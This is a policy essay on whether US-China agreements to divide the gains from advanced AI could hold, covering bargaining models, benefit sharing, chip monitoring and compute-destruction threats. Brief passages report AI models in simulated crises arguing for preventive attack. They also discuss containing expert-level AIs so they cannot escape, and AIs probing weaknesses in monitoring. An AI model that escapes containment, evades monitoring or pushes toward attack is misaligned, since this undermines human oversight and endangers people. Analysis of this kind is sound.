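If one large breach would end the game, the parties can try to keep every possible breach small. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that the powers could agree to grow in proportion, keeping their relative strength roughly where it was when they signed. If one side grew too fast or tried to take more than its share, the other would retaliate. Each side would then face many small decisions about whether to keep the deal instead of one enormous one.

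For an agreed division to hold, each side must be able to see the other's resources and capabilities, and must care enough about future cooperation. Growth must also be balanced so that no single act of cheating is decisive. The American and Soviet agreements on nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and inspections to let each side monitor the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation and had less to gain from cheating. Some proposals for AI would keep each side's compute vulnerable for the same reason.

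In another of Fearon's models, which Powell discusses, two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. They never fight if each small gain in territory brings only a small gain in strength. But they may fight if a piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, brings a sudden jump in strength. In Powell's version, war is guaranteed only if the jump raises the chance of winning by at least d/(1−d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

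In this model, the stronger state makes a series of small demands, each just mild enough for the other to accept. This keeps the peace but doesn't protect the original division. A state that wants to keep its share has to resist early demands that hardly seem worth a fight. Finland faced this kind of choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union asked for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

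An intelligence explosion would make it difficult to keep the steps small. Suppose both powers agree to double their AI capabilities once a year, but one secretly doubles its own every six months. After one month, it will be about 6 per cent ahead. If both powers progress 12 times as fast, it will be twice as capable as its rival after one month. Monthly inspections could catch the breach early in the slower case, but might come too late in the faster one. The Forethought essay also warns that it might be relatively easy for a state to build the decisive technologies in secret.

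The punishment also has to fit the breach. Under the grim strategy, one mistaken accusation would end cooperation for good. If inspectors raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, the deal would have about an even chance of collapsing within 14 years. Milder retaliation would let the parties recover from mistakes, but it would also reduce the penalty for small breaches.

Even a deal that nobody breaks may become too expensive to maintain. Powell points out that a state may prefer a war to paying forever for the forces that deter one. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Two powers that have to match each other's growth in AI could face a similar cost, which would grow with their capabilities.

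### Fixed terms and reviews

A shorter deal, such as the 20-year agreement mentioned earlier, requires less trust. A government that expects to gain from the next agreement also has some reason to keep the current one.

The Forethought essay suggests that the Antarctic Treaty might not have been possible without its 30-year review clause. But no signatory could have used a few years' head start in Antarctica to overpower all the others, so none had much reason to race before the review. A head start in AI might be far more valuable, which would give countries more reason to race before a similar review.

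If one power has become stronger by the time the agreement expires, it will insist on better terms. Each power therefore has a reason to build up its strength before the talks, and the original deal may collapse when the talks start. An expiry date could delay the race for a while, but the powers would then race to get ahead before that date.

A known end date also weakens the threat of punishment. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard argument, which works backwards from the end. In the last round, neither side can punish the other later, so both break the deal. Both sides expect this in the second-to-last round, so neither can deter the other by threatening to stop cooperating in the last round, and both break the deal in that earlier round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

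Real governments may not reason this far ahead, and a treaty could avoid having a known last round. The parties could, for example, renew a 20-year deal every year so that it always had about 20 years to run. Even if they were unsure whether the deal would continue, they could still have enough to lose by cheating that they would comply. With the payoffs used above, a government that valued future gains as much as present ones would comply if, in each round, it thought the deal had at least a 53 per cent chance of surviving to the next.

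Frequent renewal brings back some of the uncertainty that the deal was supposed to remove. A power that pulls ahead can refuse to renew, and its rival will then know roughly when its protection will end. A review that leaves the old terms in force until both sides agree to change them gives the weaker side more protection. But this protection still depends on the stronger side respecting the terms once it has the power to ignore them.

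### AI systems that bind their own state

If a government could make it impossible for itself to back down, it could make threats and promises that nobody would believe today. The Forethought essay proposes giving AI systems the authority to retaliate against a breach, even when retaliation no longer serves their state's interest. It compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for ensuring nuclear retaliation. Unlike Dead Hand, an AI could match its response to the size of the breach.

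Fearon's analysis helps explain the attraction. A declining power attacks partly because everyone knows it will give in later. If it could commit to fighting next year, when the leader would make larger demands, it would have less need to fight now.

In the worked example, however, a commitment to fight would not be enough. With a 90 per cent chance of victory and a cost of 0.1, the leader could expect 0.8 from a war next year, so it would rather fight than concede 0.4 and keep 0.6. Automated retaliation would have to raise the leader's cost of fighting from 0.1 to at least 0.3, which would require weapons that still worked after the leader had pulled ahead.

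The leader could instead bind itself by placing the terms of the deal in an AI-controlled system able to damage the leader's own country if the leader broke them. If the leader had promised the other side 0.4 next year, the damage would have to be at least 0.4 to cancel the gain from cheating. The two sides would inspect each other's systems to check that they worked as described.

But inspection may not be enough. A power can build a system to detect and punish its own breaches, but its rival may find it very difficult to tell whether the system will do so. The owner might have hidden a way to switch it off, or it might behave differently in a crisis than it did in tests. The owner's AI might also improve enough after the inspection to defeat the older system. The system has to keep working even when its owner is strongest, which is when the owner has the most to gain by escaping it.

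Two AI systems that work as intended could still start a conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that systems developed separately may start with different beliefs about which threats are real, so one side could mistake the other's sincere threat for a bluff. Developers might also rush to commit their systems to favourable terms before their rivals do. Agreeing later on a common rule for judging offers may not help much, because each side would favour a different rule and they would have to bargain over that too. The Center therefore suggests that developers coordinate before building the systems.

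*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives another reason for caution about putting AI in charge of retaliation. It reports an experiment in which leading AI models played the parts of states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. One of them justified bold action partly on the grounds that, according to the scenario, the opportunity might not come again. The result suggests that the models could reason their way to a preventive attack when told that their chance to act may soon pass, though with prompts like that it doesn't show how readily they would attack in general.

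### Making each side need the other

A state has less reason to break a deal if breaking it would badly damage its own economy. The Forethought essay suggests that the powers could gradually merge functions that both now perform, so that each comes to rely on the other. Early members of what became the European Union merged their trade policy and competition regulation, and some later gave up their own currencies. One explicit aim was to make conflict between them harder to imagine.

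In Powell's formula, mutual dependence raises d, the share of the prize that a conflict would destroy. If breaking off relations would destroy a third of the prize rather than a fifth, the smallest shift in power that could cause a breakdown would rise from 25 points to 50. Factories would stop receiving parts, or power stations would stop receiving fuel, without anyone having to decide to impose the penalty, as they would with a threat of retaliation.

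The dependence has to be mutual. If only one side relies on the other, the supplier can coerce the customer, and the customer has a reason to look for alternatives. China, for example, is already trying to build its own supply of AI chips while American export controls limit what it can buy. A government that agreed to depend on a rival might also keep spare factories in case the deal failed, which would leave it with less to lose if it did.

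The European precedent gives reason to hope that former enemies can keep the peace, but less reason to hope that an agreed division of the gains from AI would hold. France and West Germany integrated over decades, under American protection, and neither expected to gain a decisive advantage over the other within a few years. The United States and China would have to start from deep distrust and might have much less time.

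Advanced AI could also make the powers less dependent on each other. A country that needs foreign chips, medicines or machine parts today might need far fewer if its AI could design substitutes and run the factories that made them. The country leading in AI would probably reach that point first. It would then have less to lose and more to gain by breaking the deal, while its rival still depended on it. To prevent this, the powers would have to share something the leader's AI couldn't quickly replace, perhaps control of the AI itself or of a jointly built enforcer.

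## Sharing income and access while one side keeps control

An income-sharing deal requires less of the leader than any other deal, because the leader keeps its AI and only has to pay, often in return for the other side's promise not to build a rival system. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups the ways to share benefits by stage of production. A leader can share inputs to AI such as chips, data and skilled people, let others use the finished systems, or pass on some of the proceeds through cash transfers, company shares or a global development fund.

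Some benefits are much easier to take back than others. A developer can cut off a foreign customer's access to its servers at once, but it cannot recall a model that the customer has already downloaded. Chips in the recipient's own data centres also stay there, and the recipient could use them to train a competing model. Benefits that are harder to take back tend to give the recipient more help in rejoining the race.

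### How a share changes the race

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the winner would normally keep all of it. If both sides agree that the winner will give the loser a share b, winning is worth 1−b and losing is worth b, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 1−2b. Promising 20 per cent narrows the gap to 0.6, and promising half closes it.

With less at stake, each side should be less willing to take risks to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that cuts precautions is therefore more likely to win, but if it wins,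 its AI is more likely to cause a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1−e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Sharing the prize lowers enmity, but by a smaller proportion than it narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose that losing everything would be as bad as a disaster. If the loser gets a share b, the winner keeps 1−b, and both get 0 in a disaster. Enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the value of winning, so e = (1−2b)/(1−b). A share of 20 per cent narrows the gap from 1 to 0.6 but lowers enmity only from 1 to 0.75, because the winner also has less to lose in a disaster.

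If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams with μ = 1, so dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

| Share promised to the loser | Enmity | Risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities | Risk of disaster if both teams know both |
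|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 44% | 63% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 33% | 56% |
| One third | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

The percentages depend heavily on μ, which nobody can measure for a real race. The finding that lower enmity reduces the risk is more dependable, because it holds at every level of information in the model.

The race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader then cuts its precautions most if the runner-up is close behind. This complicates any deal that relies on inspections, which might reveal a close race just before the deal collapses. More competitors usually also add to the danger. With five teams, no sharing and no information, the risk in the example rises from 50 to 80 per cent, so a leader has a safety reason to pay even minor competitors to stay out.

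A much smaller share would be enough for powers as cautious as those in the logarithmic model. Promising the loser 1 per cent would leave it with 100 units instead of 1 and halve enmity.

But a promise changes behaviour only if the other side believes it. If both linear powers think the winner has a 30 per cent chance of handing over the promised third, they will race as hard as if the winner were certain to hand over 10 per cent.

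### Technology in exchange for restraint

The closest precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty gave them a right to share in civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, describes how this came about. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Other governments, some of them capable of building a bomb, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The superpowers therefore revised their draft, and the final text of 1968 commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses.

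Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. It is hard to know how much the exchange contributed to this, since a nuclear-armed ally also protected many countries. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the United States saw the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint when ratifying it.

Civilian nuclear aid may have backfired. Some studies that Stafford and Trager review found that countries receiving it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. But one of those studies also found that countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made membership a condition of aid, which persuaded some countries to join.

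Stafford and Trager then ask when a similar trade would work for AI. In their model, a leader and a laggard accumulate discoveries over many rounds. Any new discovery by the side that is ahead might be transformative, which would end the race and leave the winner permanently better off and the loser permanently worse off. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both sides.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share the discovery that ends the race. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to competing.

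The laggard accepts a deal only if it is far enough behind to have little hope of winning. The leader usually accepts only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, although it may also pay a laggard that is too far behind to threaten it if it is worried enough about accidents. In one of the paper's examples, the deal works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

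In that example, the harm from losing is four times the benefit from winning. When Stafford and Trager make the two equal, the leader refuses to share no matter how far behind the laggard is. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of deal easier to reach, because the leader is more afraid of being overtaken.

In the model, sharing does not by itself help the laggard catch up, since the leader gives away knowledge only as fast as it gains more. But the laggard might also do research in secret. The leader's gifts keep it from falling further behind, so every secret discovery would bring it closer. If the leader expects secret research to pay off for the laggard, it will not share. The deal can work without monitoring the laggard if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are frequent or damaging enough that secret research is not worth it.

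This deal suits the United States and China poorly if only a few months separate them, because a laggard that close behind would refuse it. The deal also leaves the main prize to the leader, who shares useful technology for a while and then wins. Similarly, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers asked other countries to give up the bomb but kept their own arsenals, committing only to disarm at some unspecified time. The treaty is a better precedent for compensating middle powers than for compensating a great power that accepts second place.

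### Pledged profits and shares in rival companies

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of their profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, cite it as an example of sharing benefits deliberately rather than waiting for markets to spread them.

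Suppose that world output is $120 trillion a year, and a company pledges a fifth of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output, or $1.2 trillion. If it made $3 trillion, it would owe $360 billion. Signing the pledge costs a company little while such profits seem unlikely, and may win it some goodwill.

A company's pledge is a weak guarantee for a rival government because it does not bind the state where the company operates. Congress could tax the windfall before the company paid it out, or forbid payments to China. A government could also take over the AI and use it to design weapons, gaining power without producing any profits to share.

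Cross-holdings would transfer the claim in advance. Suppose a Chinese fund owned a fifth of the American AI companies and an American fund owned a fifth of the Chinese ones. Whichever country's companies won, the other country would own a fifth of them. This is the same as setting b at 0.2, at least for the part of the prize that reaches shareholders. Cross-holdings would also make sabotage less attractive, since a country that wrecked its rival's data centres would destroy some of its own property.

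But the shares would be subject to the laws of the country whose companies issued them. That country could freeze them, block the dividends or let the company issue so many new shares that the old ones became nearly worthless. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 without having a decisive strategic advantage. Cross-holdings would also require reversing current policy. American rules that took effect in January 2025 ban some investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and require investors to report others.

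### Why the leader would keep paying

The main weakness of all these arrangements is a commitment problem. The leader shares income and access in return for the other side's restraint because it fears competition, and once it has won, it can stop sharing.

Stafford and Trager show that a cash deal can collapse long before anyone wins. If the leader sends money but keeps its technology, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard will want to start racing again shortly before that point, so the deal unravels backwards like one with a known last round. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to threaten a race. Cash can still work in the model when discoveries are rare and the last payment is a long way off, but an intelligence explosion would bring that payment much closer.

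The leader could pay everything upfront, but the recipient could then take the money and keep racing. Shares are somewhat better, because their value depends on the leader's success, but the leader can still cancel them.

Another remedy is to give the recipient something valuable that it can seize if the payments stop, which might be data centres on its territory. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes opposition among some Americans to building data centres in the Gulf states, partly because a host government could steal the models or seize the buildings when a breakthrough seemed close. One precedent is Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. The same risk would make the controlling side's promise to share more believable.

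The leader would have difficulty providing a large enough hostage. In the Forethought example, a promise of 10 per cent would mean the winner eventually owed 1,000 units, 100 times everything it owned when it signed. The leader would have to keep adding to the hostage as it grew richer, and it could refuse to do that as easily as it could refuse to pay.

A more hopeful reply is that the winner could be generous and lose almost nothing. On the logarithmic scale, giving away 1 per cent of 10,000 units would reduce the value of its victory by about a thousandth. The loser would go from 1 unit to 100, halfway up the same scale. If the winner cared about the loser's welfare just a hundredth as much as its own, it would choose to give about 1 per cent. That is also the smallest share either power would accept in place of an even race. Between powers this cautious, a little goodwill might achieve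 much of what an enforceable treaty would.

People who control valuable technology have not always shared it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. By contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Rich states have shared their income only modestly. In 2024, donor governments gave about 0.33 per cent of their combined national income in official aid, less than half of the United Nations target.

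A winner that valued its superiority for its own sake would also give up more by sharing. The loser might receive a comfortable income and still have no protection against the winner's other demands. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could even use benefit sharing to coerce others.

### States outside the race

Most countries have no prospect of building the most advanced AI, so a leader would not need to pay them to stay out of the race. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people in these countries still have a moral claim to benefit, even if they contributed nothing directly. One of their five arguments appeals to human rights, though they accept that it loses force once people have food, health care and education. Another is that every invention draws on shared knowledge. They treat this claim to material benefits as separate from any right to a say over the technology.

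Leaders may also have selfish reasons to share. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses offering access to AI resources to persuade countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. It describes one proposal in which an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both took part, other countries would have a strong reason to join.

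*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a more ambitious body called a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would give its members legitimate access to powerful systems, perhaps from a laboratory they owned together. A country that could rely on such access would lose less by falling behind, so it would have less reason to race.

Some sharing of access may be unnecessary because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Access also does little for people without computers or reliable internet, and sharing the most capable systems could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones.

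Winter-Levy found American policymakers and analysts divided in 2024 over whether to keep advanced AI within a small group of allies, sell it widely, or trade it for political and safety concessions. Dennis and colleagues report that Trump administration officials have presented foreign access to American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence. In this view, exports are mainly a way to build a bloc.

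China has built an international organisation around its offer. In 2023 it proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for developing AI as a global public good while respecting each country's sovereignty. It has since promoted an AI capacity-building programme for developing countries. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a joint statement in which the leaders of that organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia, welcomed the programme.

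Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

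WAICO's priorities include training, joint research, access to AI services and matching countries' needs with suppliers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). At the Shanghai conference that accompanied the launch, developing countries were also offered 5,000 places on AI training courses (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). These benefits are real, but they do not include a fixed share of China's AI income, and the published priorities include no request that members refrain from building anything.

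They are also not an agreement between rivals. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, points out that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed in July. At the conference, Xi criticised restrictions on exports of advanced chips, the part of the American lead that China would most like Washington to share. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will give its members a real voice or simply lead them to adopt Chinese standards.

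Some members want more than training. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China can supply models fairly easily, since many Chinese developers already publish their models for anyone to download. Computing power is harder to supply. Winter-Levy judged in 2024 that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export many.

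## Separate AIs kept at equal strength

Under a parity deal, no power has to rely on another's payments, because each has its own AI to protect its share. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's team of forecasters released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

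Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend this course but give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with him from the same month, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if it happened, he would put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent.

### Counting and watching the chips

Plan A assumes that the two governments don't trust each other at all, so the deal has to work even if both cheat as hard as they can. Enforcement therefore relies on chips, because they are much easier to count than ideas. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

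The governments would first take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacturers can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. These companies would sell only to licensed customers, and both governments would send inspectors to check that they did.

The next step is a census of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. The two governments can trace many of the others through sales records. In total, they could find an estimated 98.5 per cent of all existing chips.

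Finally, the owners move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. The auditors have to check that a model really came from the training run its owner reported, and that the site isn't doing anything else. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

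If those figures are right, money is not the obstacle, but time could be. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario allows only about three years to get from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement. He also thinks it treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as side issues, although the chip supply depends on them and each would want something in return for its help.

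### Moving up in step

From the early 2030s, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable any AI may be, and they raise it at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models up to the ceiling, and people anywhere can use them. Most of the improvement comes from adding compute, because chips stay where they are while better algorithms soon spread to everyone, including anyone secretly breaking the limit.

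Under the proposal, companies publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, though separate rules cover customers' conversations. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this works better than monthly visits by government auditors, who might not understand what they saw and would leave the company a month to misbehave between visits. If companies post the logs online as the work happens, rival companies and foreign governments can read them immediately. Openness also helps those who are behind to catch up, which is one of the proposal's aims.

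In the mid-2030s, AI progress pauses once AIs are roughly as capable as the best human experts in every field. These AIs might not be fully aligned, so their owners use guarded data centres, constant monitoring and narrow network connections to keep them from escaping. The owners put huge numbers of the AIs to work on alignment, and the pause can last until the problem is solved.

Around 2040, once the governments are confident they can trust the AIs, they hand them what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still run daily policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for anyone attempting a coup.

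This is parity in what each side's best AI can do, not in how much AI each side has. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, gives the shares of world compute that the plan implies. The United States' share falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 per cent to 20. With equally good models, the United States could still run 1.75 times as many copies as China. That is much smaller than its original tenfold advantage, but it might still matter in a war.

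### Keeping growth even

Equal AIs would not keep the powers equal for long if one of them used its AI to grow faster. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. The ratio of American to Chinese output then rises by a quarter each year (2.5/2 = 1.25), so it almost doubles in three years and is about 9.3 times as large after ten. The weaker side would face the shift in power that can break an agreed division, even though both sides had kept to the AI ceiling.

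At ordinary growth rates this happens slowly. Over ten years, an economy growing at 5 per cent a year gains only about 21 per cent on one growing at 3 per cent. But the scenario projects that AI and robots will raise the growth of world output to about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33.

The plan therefore also limits growth. No country may more than double its economy in a year, and a compute trading scheme enforces the cap. AI-assisted industry stays inside special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

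Inspectors would have to measure growth accurately. If a country reported growth of 100 per cent a year but achieved 110, after ten years its economy would be 63 per cent larger than its rival expected. They would also have to check what the zones produced as well as how much, because a power could move factories from consumer goods to missiles without exceeding a cap on total growth.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

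The deal has a dangerous side effect. While it holds, both sides keep building data centres that they promise not to use for an intelligence explosion. If the deal breaks down, they will have far more compute to race with than they had at the start.

In Davidson's calculation, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Ten times as much compute is estimated to make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

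| Year the deal breaks down | Compute, as a multiple of 2030 | Speed, as a multiple of 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | About 14 hours |

Banned algorithms add to the problem. Companies must publish the algorithms they discover, including those the governments ban as too dangerous, so anyone who left the deal could immediately start using years' worth of them.

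Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each power could destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and would use both. Chips in each country's data centres would need a regular code from the other country to keep working. In case someone found a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Each could then seize or wreck the other's machines without firing missiles at Virginia or Beijing. If the destruction worked, both sides would be back roughly where they were before the deal.

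The idea resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an earlier threat that requires no treaty. As *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

Sabotage does less harm to the state that carries it out, because its own data centres survive unless the victim retaliates. That makes the threat easier to believe, but also easier to abuse. Without inspections, the saboteur must rely on spies to learn when a project has become dangerous, and it may have to attack targets on a nuclear power's home soil. Compute destruction offers better information and a lower risk of war, but it requires each government to deliberately put much of its economy within its rival's reach.

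### Whether anyone would carry it out

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches its missiles expects missiles in return. Davidson points out that the same threat of retaliation, applied to compute, would discourage countries from enforcing the deal. China would hold back from destroying American data centres because it would then lose its own, so an American government that understood this could break the deal and expect to keep its data centres.

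The threat to destroy data centres weakens as they come to make up more of the economy. Suppose that China catches the United States starting an intelligence explosion. Let q be the chance that this ends in catastrophe or American domination, both of which China values at 0, and let c be the share of its wealth that China would lose if both sides destroyed each other's data centres. Letting the Americans go ahead is worth 1−q to China, and stopping them is worth 1−c, so China will act only if q is greater than c. It will therefore act at a risk just over 10 per cent if data centres account for a tenth of the economy, but only above 80 per cent if they account for four fifths.

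The second case may be closer to the scenario. Davidson notes that destroying the data centres would not be enough, because the defector could quickly replace them using its robots and chip factories. Those would have to be destroyed too, along with most of the physical economy.

Destruction might also fail to remove the danger, because the Americans could copy their improved models to safety first. Both countries also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in the old ratio of ten to one. Punishing the breach would therefore reduce China's compute from roughly half of America's to a tenth. If acting would cost China half its wealth and still leave a 20 per cent risk, China would need to see a risk above 60 per cent before it acted, compared with 50 per cent if acting removed the risk entirely.

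Caution makes the threat much more believable, though. Suppose a power values resources on the logarithmic scale used earlier and expects to hold 5,000 units under the deal, which are worth 3.7 on that scale. Losing four fifths of them would leave it with 1,000 units, worth 3.0. If destruction removed the danger completely, the power would carry it out whenever the risk of losing everything exceeded about 19 per cent. The threat is most believable between governments that greatly fear losing everything, which are also the ones most likely to sign the deal.

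Kokotajlo accepts that the destruction would cause huge losses, and says he wants it to, because governments would threaten it over tariffs if the losses were small. He also accepts that a future American president, encouraged by real progress in alignment, might go ahead to superintelligence, betting that the other powers would not carry out their threats. He thinks the world would still be better off than today, because it would have had several more years to study the problem and the other powers would hold back only if they thought the risk was fairly low. This argument is reasonable if there would have been an unrestrained race without the deal, but less convincing if shortages of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion.

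The threat also has to work quickly. Davidson worries that a breach in 2040 could succeed before anyone confirmed it, or that the defector would already have disabled the codes and flown in troops to defend its data centres. Expert-level AIs might search for weaknesses in the monitoring system. He suggests all AIs should refuse such work, but concedes that people trying to strengthen the system need to look for the same weaknesses.

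More members make this harder. If Europe caught up, its data centres would have to be split between places the United States could reach and places China could reach, and neither could stop Europe without the other. China and Europe could even start an intelligence explosion together. If, for illustration, each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking the deal in any year, the chance of a breach within ten years would be about 18 per cent with two members and 63 per cent with ten. Plan A spreads AI widely to avoid a monopoly, but every new country at the frontier is another that could defect.

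One remedy, which Davidson suggests for when the stakes have grown too large for politicians, is to let AI systems order the destruction. Another is to stop building data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then broke down, there would be much less spare compute to race with. But nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Relying on better software might also produce AIs whose reasoning is harder to read. Davidson leans towards starting this way, partly because governments could add data centres later but would be very reluctant to demolish them. Kokotajlo called it a "very reasonable" alternative.

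A stricter option is to use the inspectors to stop progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit dangerous research, while people kept using today's AI. The two countries would stay equal because neither would advance. Kokotajlo mainly objects that such a halt would eventually break down, perhaps with alignment no closer to being solved. Alexander cites the record of arms control, in which the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran survived for only about two years.

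### Hidden projects

The census would miss some chips, and a government could gather them in a secret data centre. In a side story in the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party builds one beneath a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips.

Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips in view, but that figure makes more sense as a share of the world's chips. The scenario's analysis estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. China would hold only about 8 per cent of the world's compute at that point, so the upper estimate would be more than a sixth of China's total.

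Even so, the authors calculate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is plausible under their rule that a project with a tenth of the compute moves at a fifth of the speed. By that rule, a project with a thirtieth of the leader's compute would need almost 11 years to do what an unrestrained leader could do in one. The authors also expect that by 2040, lie detectors and monitoring will be good enough to show that no such project exists.

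Smuggling tests how well outsiders can count chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total compute. The gap between the low and high estimates is twice the median, so sales records alone would leave many chips unaccounted for. Inspectors inside China would do much better than researchers working from indictments and news reports. Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, and Beijing could declare them, but Washington would have no reliable list to check the declaration against.

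The bigger worry is that someone will discover a much more efficient way to build AI. Under open research, both governments would learn of it, and each could try it in secret on chips that had seemed too few to matter. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement therefore wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances. One of the scenario's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

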